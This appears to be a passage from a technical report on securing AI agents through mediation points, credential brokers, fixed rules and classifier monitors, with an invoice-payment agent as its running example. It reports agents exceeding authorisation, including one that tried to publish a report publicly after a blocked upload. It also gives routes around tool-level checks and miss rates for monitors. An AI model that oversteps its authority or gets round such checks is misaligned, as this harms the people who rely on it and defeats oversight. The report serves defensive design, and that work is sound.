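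Most of the map's verdicts, 84 of them, rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. To test part of the map, they ran thirteen experiments covering 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each run began in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the software would block regardless of a model's choices. Other runs used a real model.

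The experiments matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed two verdicts from missing to weakly protected. Li and colleagues calculate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This estimate is rough at best, because they did not choose the 25 tested mechanisms at random.

Their main finding for mediation is that access checks covered individual tools, not the whole process. A rule about which files the agent could change, or which network addresses it could contact, applied only to the tool that implemented it, not to other tools in the same program. In all 45 runs, across three programs and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could. Under all three programs, a process could also read secrets in the environment (the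 set of values a program receives when it starts) of another process run by the same user.

The clearest results on file access come from a mode in which the user has switched off the permission safeguards. In their more cautious modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user to approve. The experiments used particular versions, one model and unattended runs, with five repetitions of each real-model condition. Li and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeed, and they note that five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

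They conclude that a check outside the model is unavoidable on the path it covers but has no effect on other paths. This qualifies their own comparison of defences, which marks hooks (checks that run when an agent calls a tool) as impossible to bypass, because that holds only for calls that trigger the hook. Likewise, a 5,000-euro limit in the accounts agent's payment tool does not restrict payments the agent makes through its browser.

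### Making the other routes useless

The company can make the mediation point the only holder of a credential that the bank accepts. The bank then ignores anything the agent sends by another route. This is more practical than guarding every route separately.

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) address this problem for cloud infrastructure, using the broker that carries out certified changes in their earlier design. They require, first, that neither the agent nor the software around it hold a standing credential for changing production systems and, second, that the target reject changes from everyone except the broker and the temporary sessions it opens. Without the second condition, the agent could bypass the broker by obtaining another employee's credential.

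On Amazon's cloud, company-wide rules deny high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or a session carrying the broker's labels. The agents' roles let them read evidence and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, agents' accounts have no permission to create, alter or delete protected objects. A separate check in the cluster rejects any change that lacks a reference to the broker's certificate.

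A platform's permissions are often coarser than the company's rule. Amazon's system can restrict a session to one firewall but may not be able to restrict it to one port, so the broker sends the request through a proxy that compares the exact contents with the approved change. If neither the platform nor a compulsory proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses the request. Similarly, a bank might let the company restrict a login to account A but not to a list of approved invoices. The payment service then has to enforce the list, and the company must keep the login only in that service.

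The temporary credentials that the broker obtains last at least 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud and 60 seconds on Kubernetes. If one leaks, whoever holds it can bypass the broker until it expires, although He and Yu limit what it permits. They also keep emergency accounts for human administrators outside the agent's path, with separate authentication and auditing. Those accounts stay on the inventory because an agent that could use the treasurer's emergency login could act without going through the broker.

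Kodathala offers three remedies and ranks them from weakest to strongest. A configuration checker reports a failure if the agent's built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway. A locked network leaves the gateway as the agent's only way out, and the agent cannot reach any of the host machine's files. A credential broker keeps secrets on the gateway. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway fills in the value only after authorising the call.

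Tool checks, network rules and withheld credentials are worth combining because they fail for different reasons. If someone installs a tool that the check does not cover, the network rule still blocks the connection because it applies to every program. If someone adds the bank's address to the network's permitted list for an unrelated purpose, the agent can contact the bank but has no credential to present. Much of this independence disappears if a single administrator's account can change all three controls.

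### Complete for a named set of effects

A general-purpose computer seems to make full coverage impossible. A shell can run any program, that program can open connections or start other programs, and the next software update may add a tool that nobody has examined. Even a purpose-built system does not send everything through its checks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system with a tool gateway in its kernel. A test program in that system listed 59 paths from the agent to the system and found that 43 were mediated. The argument for complete mediation is that every function with side effects goes through the gateway. This argument depends on the other 16 paths being unable to cause effects that matter. The count also omits background work, because it covers only synchronous paths, on which the caller waits for an answer.

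Coverage can be complete for a named set of effects. *AgentKernel* (2026) uses the term "scoped complete mediation" for a design in which all policy-relevant traffic to three classes of resource (model services, tools and data stores) passes through fixed adapters. The claim is sound only if the agent and the software that coordinates it have no other way to reach those resources.

For payments, this means the company needs a list of every identity that the bank allows to debit account A, which the bank can supply. The company does not need a list of everything the agent's machine can do. The bank's list might have six entries even if the machine has thousands of programs.

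Information is harder to contain than money because, as Jarmak warns, whatever an agent can read may leave through its output. The named effects for a confidential ledger therefore have to include reading it. Ciliberto and colleagues take this approach in an example where an agent arranges a family's travel and must send a passport to a consulate. The sandbox holds the passport and never gives the agent its contents. The agent can only call a tool that sends the passport, and every such tool records the recipient. Agents must read most confidential documents to do their work, so the contents of those documents can't be withheld in this way.

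### A test for payments

The company can test this for each consequential effect by listing every identity able to cause it, attempting it from the agent's position without permission, and checking at the target that nothing changed.

An agent can put money at risk without making a payment. Kodathala tested two models on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The seven calls that served the attacker included payments, redirected scheduled transfers and two password changes. Neither a new standing order nor a new password moves money immediately, but an attacker can use either to empty the account later. The company should therefore test several effects, not only payments, using tiny amounts and its own accounts, with the bank's agreement.

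| Effect | Who should be able to cause it | Attempt without permission | What to confirm at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment from account A | Payment service, treasurer | Send one cent to another company account | Balance and pending payments are unchanged |
| A scheduled payment | Treasurer | Add a one-cent transfer for next week | The schedule is unchanged, and no money leaves on the day |
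| New bank details for a supplier | Two named finance employees | Change the account number of a test supplier | The supplier record and the bank's payee list are unchanged |
| A higher limit or a new login | Bank administrator | Raise the limit on a test account | Limits, users and passwords are unchanged |

The second column lists the names the company expects. The company should compare them with the actual user lists of the bank and the finance system. An unexpected name counts as a finding even if no one has attempted anything yet.

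The agent's own position means the same machine, user account, network and credentials as the working agent. A script can stand in for the model, because the test concerns what the boundary blocks. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, one agent's model never attempted a forbidden connection in five runs, although nothing in the software would have prevented it. Someone who looked only at the outcome would have wrongly concluded that a check had blocked the connection. Li and colleagues therefore count a block only after confirming that the attempt took place, and they judge the result from the state of the system. A tool's error message is weak evidence that nothing happened. In one KedgeFlow test, the simulated target made the change and then returned an error.

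The test also needs an attempt that should succeed, because a bank outage would block every payment and make the controls appear to work. Jarmak requires that the enforcing system deny the agent's ordinary identity, that an identity with temporary permission complete the intended action, and that closely related destructive actions still fail. For example, an agent with permission to send one cent to the company's second account should be able to make that payment, but should not be able to send two cents or pay a third account.

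Jarmak builds this into an audit of a live boundary, which starts from the authority of one deployed agent:

1. List every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through helper services, services that issue credentials and interfaces that change policy. For each action, record the identity that enforces the limit, the resources at risk and the observation that shows whether the system permits or denies it.
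2. Check whether any credential available to the agent can damage both the live data and its backups. For the accounts agent, these are the payment ledger and its copies. If one credential reaches both, separate them before working on prompts or filters.
3. Make one identity that routinely has write access read-only, add a narrow temporary permission for one operation, and test both as above.
4. Take a recent claim by the agent that it finished a task and check it against the system of record. If the agent reported that it paid invoice 4471, the payment should appear on the bank statement.

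A pass applies only to the configuration that the company tested, so Jarmak repeats the boundary tests after any change to a role, a permission, a delegation path or a tool's interface. He and Yu made three direct attempts on KedgeFlow's simulated target, which rejected them all. They caution that these rejections did not show that an operating system would keep the target's credential from an agent, because their test program knew the credential. The rejections also did not show that the researchers had found every program able to change the target.

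The company can look for routes it missed by regularly checking the bank statement against the mediation point's log. Every debit should match a request that the mediation point allowed, except for payments the treasurer made in person. If any other debit has no match, money has moved by a route missing from the inventory.

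## What inspecting a request can and cannot establish

Even when every payment request reaches the mediation point, the check can fail because the mediation point and the payment service interpret the same request differently. The service then makes a different payment from the one the mediation point approved.

### From a tool call to a frozen request

Inspection takes seven steps. In the invoice case, assume that invoice 4471 comes from the supplier Müller Papier and that the company has added a rule allowing payments only to bank accounts in its supplier register.

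1. Parse the call. The mediation point turns the agent's text into named fields: operation, invoice number, amount, payee and account to debit.
2. Put the fields into canonical form, a single fixed way of writing each request.
3. Resolve names to actual resources. "Müller Papier" becomes supplier 212, whose registered bank account ends in 417.
4. Attach the principal and the task, here the finance employee who started tonight's invoice run and the grant for that run.
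5. Evaluate the policy. The invoice is on the approved list, the amount is at most 5,000 euros, account A is the agreed account to debit and the payee's account is in the register, so the answer is "allow".
6. Freeze the request, by storing the resolved version where the agent cannot change it and signing its fingerprint.
7. Execute the stored version. The payment service never acts on the agent's original text.

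Many tool calls use JSON, a text format in which each field has a name and a value. If a call contains the field "amount" twice, once with 1840 and once with 18400, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. A program with German settings may read "1.840" as 1,840 euros, while one with English settings reads it as 1 euro 84. The mediation point should refuse such calls, because it could read the amount differently from the payment service. Surapani and colleagues recommend that arguments have fixed types and bounds, and that tools separate choices with different consequences, such as drafting and sending an email. A payment tool could accept only a whole number of cents, which removes the need for a decimal point.

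Fatmi illustrates canonical form with three versions of a request to send an email. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third adds an empty field and a space after the message text. Faramesh reduces all three to the same bytes, so they have the same fingerprint and get the same decision. Dropping the extra space is safe in an email but could change the meaning of a password or file name, so whoever writes the conversion has to know which differences matter for each tool. The system also has to execute the canonical version, because otherwise it runs a slightly different request from the one it checked.

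The tool name in a request also has to be resolved to a specific version of the tool. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's description can be vague, malicious or out of date. For example, a tool called "prepare payment" might only have saved a draft when the company wrote its policy, but a later version might also submit the payment. They therefore want the mediation point to tie each tool to a version and a fingerprint of its description, and they want the company to review its policy when either changes.

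The principal and the task have to come from a source the agent cannot alter. Surapani and colleagues point out that a policy may depend on facts such as the purpose of a request. If the system cannot supply those facts reliably, it will either refuse too much or rely on statements from the model it is supposed to control. In Kodathala's gateway, users sign each message with their own key, including a nonce that exposes copies. Every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway ignores what the agent's program reports about the current user.

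Kodathala measured what the signature adds by reconstructing nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the agent's owner was entitled to do, such as running a shell command. A policy that does not check identity must permit such a request for everyone or for no one. Checking identity does not help when planted text misleads an agent that is working for the right person, as with the confused deputy. Only the rules on arguments and frequency can then stop the payment.

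### When the payment service looks up the payee again

The system can perform the first five steps correctly and still pay the wrong person. For example, the mediation point looks up Müller Papier, finds the account ending in 417 and allows the payment. Two seconds later, an intruder changes the supplier's record to an account ending in 902. The payment service then receives an instruction to pay Müller Papier 1,840 euros, does its own lookup of the name and sends the money to the account ending in 902. The log accurately records an approved payment to a registered supplier.

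If the frozen request contains the account number, the payment service does not need to look it up. Silverlock uses an adapter to translate between the harness and the service. The adapter builds a complete request, including the recipient and every argument that affects the request's scope. The access engine authorises that request, and the adapter executes the same one.

Ordinary web security does not provide this guarantee. Silverlock discusses DPoP, a standard way to tie a credential to a secret key. The sender proves possession of the key with each request, but the proof covers only the web address and the method (whether the request reads or submits data), not the body, where a payment request would usually carry its amount and payee. The same proof would therefore be valid whether the request was for 1,840 euros or 18,400 euros.

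Fatmi's signed permissions cover a request's content because each one is tied to the fingerprint of the canonical request. In the Faramesh tests, all 10,000 attempts to use a valid permission for a different request failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated version of the policy.

Freezing a payment prevents substitution but can preserve an outdated fact. If Müller Papier changed banks a minute after the check, the frozen payment would go to the old account. The broker in He and Yu's paper would detect this because it rechecks the evidence just before paying. The payment should then go through inspection again, because silently replacing the account number would reintroduce the original flaw.

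### What tool checks and network checks can read

A tool check can read the operation and its arguments because it inspects the call itself. A network check inspects the connection, and the traffic is usually encrypted. According to Silverlock, it can usually read the destination and some technical details. It can enforce a rule about the method or the recipient only if the protocol exposes that information or the encrypted connection ends at a trusted point where the company can read the traffic.

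| Situation | Tool check | Network check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to pay 18,400 euros instead of 1,840 | Reads the amount and refuses | Finds the same bank address both times |
| The agent asks for the balance instead of making a payment | Reads the operation | Can distinguish them only if it can read the method or the full address |
| A script contacts the bank without using the payment tool | Receives no call to check | Can block the connection |
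| The payment tool also sends a copy of the invoice elsewhere | Has only the declared arguments | Can block the unknown address, if the tool's traffic passes through it |

The condition in the last row is often not met. A tool that runs on a supplier's server opens its own connections from there, and the company's network check cannot inspect them.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check and find the same trade-off that Errico does between context and resistance to bypass. The bank can enforce a limit on account A more reliably than anyone else, but it cannot know whether the finance employee asked for this payment.

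### Two tests of fixed rules

Kodathala's policy applies three rules in order. First, each tool has a list of roles that may use it, and by default the gateway refuses any tool not in the policy. Second, the gateway checks the arguments against lists of permitted or forbidden file paths, web addresses and recipients, and against a maximum size for written files. Third, it limits how often the agent can use each tool in a set period. Refused calls don't count towards this limit, so an attacker cannot use it up with requests that the gateway refuses.

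Kodathala first measured how 15 language models behaved without the gateway in eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*. Each scenario ran five times with different levels of output randomness, and a single dangerous call in any run counted as a failure to refuse. Among the 14 models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The other model refused one of the four scenarios its provider allowed. The most expensive model cost about 20 times as much per case as the cheapest and refused half of the attacks.

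With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached its tool. This was expected, because the test fixed the caller's role as a non-owner and every scenario needed an owner-only tool. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block calls to it. The result does show that the decision no longer depends on the choice of model.

A second experiment shows the same independence. Kodathala gave models a log containing a hidden instruction to leak data, and lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). One model refused at the shortest length but tried to leak the data at all three longer lengths. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across five models because it never read the log.

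The banking tests from AgentDojo are more informative because the agent acts with the user's own authority. The main rule allowed payments only to known payees. Kodathala tested each of two models on 20 pairs of a user task and a planted instruction, with and without the gateway. No attack succeeded in either condition, although the gateway blocked the seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. Kodathala attributes the blocking entirely to the payee list and expects any fixed policy with the same list to produce the same result.

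Kodathala, the paper's only author, built and tested the gateway. The paper reports an added delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds, which seems too short for the two encrypted database writes that each decision is supposed to include. The gateway is not designed to detect deceptive text, judge whether a permitted action is sensible or stop owners from doing damage within their authority. It also cannot detect a series of permitted calls that together cause harm. Kodathala did not use a shared test to compare the gateway with defences inside the agent's own program.

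Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a firewall that extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. They report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The harmless calls included database queries, file reads, requests to web services and text processing, so a company whose agent mostly makes payments could have a very different rate of false denials. A fixed set of 48 attacks also gives little indication of what an attacker could do after studying the rules.

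### Fixed rules and model judgement

A 5,000-euro limit allows a payment of 5,000.00 euros and blocks one of 5,000.01, whatever reason the agent gives. The company can test the rule with those two amounts, and an auditor can apply it again years later. But if the employee tells the agent to "pay the Müller invoice" and the approved list contains invoices from two suppliers called Müller, the rules permit either payment.

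Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model classifier that replaces the user's approval for many of a coding agent's actions. Users had been accepting 93% of approval prompts, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

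One of Anthropic's examples resembles the case of the two Müllers. A user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The classifier is meant to block this because the user never identified that job. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own request, and removes tool results because an attacker may have written them. The classifier therefore cannot check whether the agent found a job number in a real result or invented it.

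*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex. Most actions run inside a sandbox without review. When Codex asks to act outside it, a second agent approves or refuses the request. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the second agent refused seven.

The developers' own error rates are below, with Aegis for comparison. "Overeager" actions are the agent's attempts to help that exceed what the user authorised.

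| Check | Harmful actions it allowed | Ordinary actions it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions; 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 8.5% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% of the same 52; 5.7% of the same 1,000 | 0.4% of the same 10,000 |
| Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox, some perhaps rightly refused |
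| Aegis | None of 48 curated attacks | 1.2% of 500 harmless calls |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each check was tested on different material. Auto mode's two stages are comparable, and they show that interrupting people less lets more dangerous actions through. The first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged and releases most of it, including some dangerous actions. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses minor.

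Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In the invoice case, "sort out the Müller account" would not authorise new bank details. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no change worth its side effects.

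These error rates look better next to those of human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behaviour was under study. One approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a finance employee who knows the suppliers might do better.

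Model judgement is also harder to audit. Kodathala archived the transcripts of the 15-model test because providers change the models behind their services and nobody can repeat the runs on a fixed version. A company that uses a hosted classifier can likewise store the verdict and the stated reasons, but an auditor who resubmits the request may get a different answer from a different model. Trębacz and colleagues write that their system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". People who tested it for weaknesses found ways to mislead it, and they do not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

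Fixed rules can also be badly written. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything, so this rule lets harmful Python commands through every time. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such rules when a user switches it on, but Anthropic concedes that its list of them is incomplete.

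The two kinds of check work best when the model cannot override the rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewing agent replaces the person who would have answered the prompt, but turning it on does not enable network access or weaken file protections. A company could similarly let a model hold payments that the rules allow, but never release payments that they forbid. If the model misses a fraudulent payment, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone, and a payment held by mistake is delayed.

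### When permitted payments add up

The supplier who splits a 14,700-euro job into three invoices of 4,900 euros can get past both kinds of check if they are applied to each request separately, because only the total is forbidden.

A cumulative cap gives the rule a memory. Let *a* be the amount of the new payment, and *T* the total that the company has already approved for the same bank account in the past 30 days. The mediation point allows the payment only if

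a ≤ 5,000 and T + a ≤ 10,000

The first invoice brings the total to 4,900 euros and the second to 9,800. The mediation point refuses the third because it would bring the total to 14,700. By then the supplier has received 9,800 euros, so the cap has reduced the loss but not prevented it.

If the company applies the cap by calendar month, the supplier can collect 9,800 euros on 31 July and another 9,800 on 1 August. A rolling 30-day total prevents this. The mediation point must add each payment to *T* when it approves the payment, without waiting for the bank's confirmation. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together after the first invoice, it would check both against a total of 4,900 euros and approve both. Kodathala's frequency limits would not catch the split invoices because they count calls rather than euros, and three payments in a month is normal.

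A supplier can still evade the cap by using two bank accounts or waiting a month, while an honest supplier who delivers 12,000 euros' worth of paper every month will exceed it. The company could set separate caps based on expected orders, or add up all invoices that belong to one purchase order, but each refinement only catches a pattern that someone has already thought of.

Amounts of money can be added up, but no simple sum shows when permitted reads have revealed too much. For example, an agent that may read the staff list and each department's total salary can work out the exact salary of anyone who is alone in a department. Surapani and colleagues, like Errico, want checks to take account of the earlier steps in a task. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet does this simply, by closing outgoing routes once the agent has read protected data, whatever the agent might deduce from it.

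### Testing the inspection

The company can test inspection with the payment service disconnected, so that no money moves. It sends the same request in different encodings, changing the field order, adding extra spaces, and storing the "ü" in Müller as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate accent. All must produce the same fingerprint and decision, unless the mediation point rejects the encoding as invalid. A name with a Latin letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one must not resolve to the same supplier.

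The company then starts from the valid request for invoice 4471 and changes one argument at a time.

| Change | Decision under the company's rules |
|---|---|
| Amount of 5,000.00 euros | Allow |
| Amount of 5,000.01 euros | Deny |
| An invoice that is not on the approved list | Deny |
| Debit account B | Deny |
| A payee's account that is not in the register | Deny |
| Amount of 4,840 euros | Allow |
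| Another registered supplier as payee | Allow |

The last two answers follow the company's rules, but the company would probably not want them. No rule requires the amount or the payee to match the invoice, so an agent could pay 4,840 euros against an invoice for 1,840 or pay the wrong supplier. The test reveals this gap because it includes changes that should affect the answer, even where the policy does not yet mention them.

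To test freezing, the company connects a simulated payment service and changes a test supplier's bank details between the decision and execution. The payment must either go to the account the mediation point checked or stop.

Finally, the company runs a few months of ordinary requests through the policy and asks someone who did not write the rules to judge each denial. It should count unfinished tasks as well as refused calls. If a check wrongly refuses 1.2% of calls, as Aegis did, and a nightly run makes 50 payments, about 45% of runs will include at least one false denial, assuming the errors are independent.

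## What must happen when a request is denied

If a payment tool reserves money in account A and creates a draft before it consults the mediation point, denying an 18,400-euro request comes too late. The company cannot use the reserved money, and someone may later submit the draft. Errico therefore requires that a denied or suspended action have no effect on the target system. Likewise, if the agent submits ten payments in one call and the policy forbids the eighth, the mediation point has to check all ten before the service pays the first.

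A denial must also take a form that the harness cannot mistake for a result. If a tool returns "payment not permitted" where it normally returns a receipt, the system depends on the model to recognise the denial. Kodathala's gateway instead sends a protocol error, which the harness can recognise without relying on the model.

The mediation point must record each denial, and Errico requires the record to include the matching rule and the reason. A denied request may be the only trace of a failed attack. In Silverlock's example of the hijacked finance agent, the log contains one denial from the harness and another from the network, so an investigator can tell that the agent tried two routes to the same destination.

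A denial must leave no permission that anyone could use later. If the system obtains a temporary bank credential and then refuses the payment at its last check, the harness may still be able to make the payment unless the system also cancels the credential. It is simpler to issue no credentials until every check has passed.

### Four answers short of a plain yes

Some requests need more information, a person's judgement or a smaller scope.

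| Answer | When it fits | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The policy forbids the action | A payment of 18,400 euros |
| Ask for more evidence | A fact is missing, or two sources conflict | The purchase order for invoice 4471 is missing |
| Defer to a person | The decision needs someone's judgement or authority | The supplier's bank details changed yesterday |
| Allow with narrower terms | A smaller version of the request is acceptable | The agent asks for the whole supplier register and receives only tonight's suppliers |

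Designs use different names for these answers. Errico calls the second "defer" and the third "step-up", while Fatmi's "defer" usually means waiting for a human. Approving a narrower version of a request works better for reads than for payments. If the mediation point cut an 18,400-euro payment to 5,000 euros, the company would have paid part of an invoice without anyone deciding to. The narrowed request also has to go through inspection, and the agent has to be told what actually ran.

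Errico's four action classes determine how the system can respond to a request. It must always deny a forbidden action, even if the request says that the chief executive urgently needs a database deleted. For the accounts agent, raising its own payment limit belongs in this class. Errico calls the next two classes context-dependent deny and context-dependent allow, because the session's context can reverse the policy's usual answer. When the context supports an action that the policy would normally deny, the system either allows it or asks a person, depending on its confidence.

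Context-dependent allow carries the most risk, because misreading the context can cause an effect that the written policy would have prevented. For payments, a company could reduce that risk by always sending these cases to a person.

The system must put a request in the fourth class and suspend it if a rule depends on a fact missing from the session, two rules of equal priority conflict, or a confidence score falls below a set threshold. Any action that depends on the suspended request must also wait. For example, while the payment of invoice 4471 is suspended, the agent cannot tell the supplier that the money is on its way, but it can go on to invoice 4472. If nobody resolves a suspended request in time, the system denies it by default. The specification also limits how many requests can be suspended in one session, and the system denies any beyond that limit.

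### When the check itself breaks down

A mediation point that fails closed must deny a request when any of several failures occurs. If it cannot read the request, it cannot determine what the payment service would do with it. If the policy engine does not answer in time, nobody has authorised the payment. A stale policy can give a clear but wrong answer, for example if the company lowered the limit an hour ago from 5,000 to 3,000 euros and the mediation point still has the old copy. Each copy therefore needs a maximum age, after which the mediation point denies requests. If the log is unreachable, the payment would leave no decision record. If the store of used nonces is unreachable, the mediation point cannot check whether it has already accepted the same request.

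Silverlock applies this rule to the Trust Ratchet, which removes capabilities when an agent reads protected data. The harness holds the data back until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. If there is a timeout, an error, a conflict or a missing confirmation, the agent does not receive the data.

In practice, a product may let an action proceed when the check on it malfunctions. In Anthropic's July 2025 reference for Claude Code hooks, exit code 0 means the hook succeeded, and exit code 2 blocks the tool call. After any other code, the user sees an error message and execution continues, so a hook that crashed before reaching its decision could let through the command it was supposed to stop. Newer versions include a setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but the default in most cases is still to continue.

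Errico's specification is inconsistent about failing open. Its core requirements prohibit any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy, but its description of the software-library design lets the operator choose between failing open and failing closed, and only recommends failing closed.

### What failing closed costs

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes. If a decision service is available 99.9% of the time and the agent must stop whenever it is down, the expected stoppage is

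(1 − 0.999) × 43,200 ≈ 43 minutes

If each request needs two such services, and they fail independently, the agent can work only when both are available:

(1 − 0.999²) × 43,200 ≈ 86 minutes

A policy engine, a log and a nonce store together bring the figure to about 130 minutes, because each safeguard the mediation point must consult adds another way for legitimate work to stop.

A nightly invoice run can usually start again an hour later. An agent that freezes stolen payment cards can't wait as easily, because the thief keeps spending while the check is down. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop every payment by overloading the log. And a company whose payments stop too often may create an emergency bypass and then leave it open.

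Whether an agent must stop when the classifier is unavailable can depend on the consequences of the action. Anthropic's auto mode already varies its checks this way, since file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. A programmer can review and undo those edits through version control. A classifier outage therefore need not stop the agent from reading code.

For the accounts agent, the company could keep a signed copy of a few low-risk rules at the mediation point. During an outage, the agent could still read the approved-invoice list, but payments would stop. The mediation point would store records locally until the log was available again. This would still follow the policy, because the company would have decided in advance which actions may continue and for how long. Reading a confidential ledger should stop along with payments, because nobody can reverse a disclosure.

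The company can also run a second copy of the decision service. If each copy is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about 2.6 seconds in 30 days. In practice they will share some causes of failure, such as a faulty policy update sent to both.

### Stopping, asking or trying again

After a denial, an agent can stop, ask someone or try something else. In one experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server whose login banner told them not to proceed. The credentials worked, so the banner was the only barrier. Claude Code agents withdrew even when their instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the banner more weight than that claim.

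Some agents largely ignore a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the available documents could not answer. With an ordinary search tool, three of the agents declined to answer 24.4% of the time on average. When the tool explicitly refused, they declined 83.7% of the time. For two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. These refusals concerned missing information rather than permission, so the results do not show how the same models would treat a blocked payment. They are still a reason to take the status of invoice 4471 from the payment service rather than from the agent's report.

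After a denial, an agent may try a safer route or a worse one. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. When auto mode denies an action, it instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, but only the check on the agent's next action can enforce this.

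Repeated denials should count towards suspension. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. OpenAI's Auto-review interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. An agent denied once after every five approvals would never reach either of OpenAI's limits, but a session limit of 20 would stop it after about 120 reviewed actions. Counting denials over both short and long periods therefore catches more patterns of repeated denial.

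Denied requests have to be counted separately from ordinary rate limits. Kodathala's limits, for instance, ignore refused calls, so an agent could make any number of forbidden requests without reaching them. A company might also suspend the agent the first time it attempts a forbidden action, but tolerate a few requests with a missing purchase order. An attacker could trigger denials to halt the invoice run, so the suspension should apply to only one task and bring in a person who can read the record.

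The same person should be careful about treating denials as evidence that the policy is too strict. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A company should widen a task template only if the denials coincide with failed legitimate work and the resource owner agrees.

### How much to tell the agent

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that the content of a denial can inform the caller. The usual defence is to give every refused request the same short reply with a reference number, and to record the detailed reason in a log that the agent cannot read. An employee who needs to know why a payment failed can look up the number. Chinaei records each denial as a separate event and links it to the agent's next tool call, so that later checks can take the denial into account. This approach is deliberately cautious and will flag some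 harmless calls.

Minimal denial messages make agents less effective. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares agents that received a bare denial with agents that were also told what was missing. With this feedback, one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made about 1.4 attempts per denied action instead of 1.9. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%, for example by obtaining a missing confirmation and repeating the call. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

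Kodathala's gateway returns the specific reason for a denial to the caller as well as the log. A company could compromise by explaining only faults in the request itself, such as a missing invoice number or a badly formatted date. The agent already has that information and can correct the mistake. Denials that depend on protected records, other people's permissions or the policy's thresholds would get the uniform message.

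### Why people approve without reading

People who answer many permission prompts stop reading them, so sending every doubtful request to a person is less safe than it seems. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own replacement for those prompts.

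Reviewers of agent-written code show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval rates among repeat reviewers rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, another coding agent. Rates for Codex and Cursor changed by two points or less, but those figures come from few reviewers. Better code could explain part of the rise, and the researchers caution against reading the differences between agents as causal. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust.

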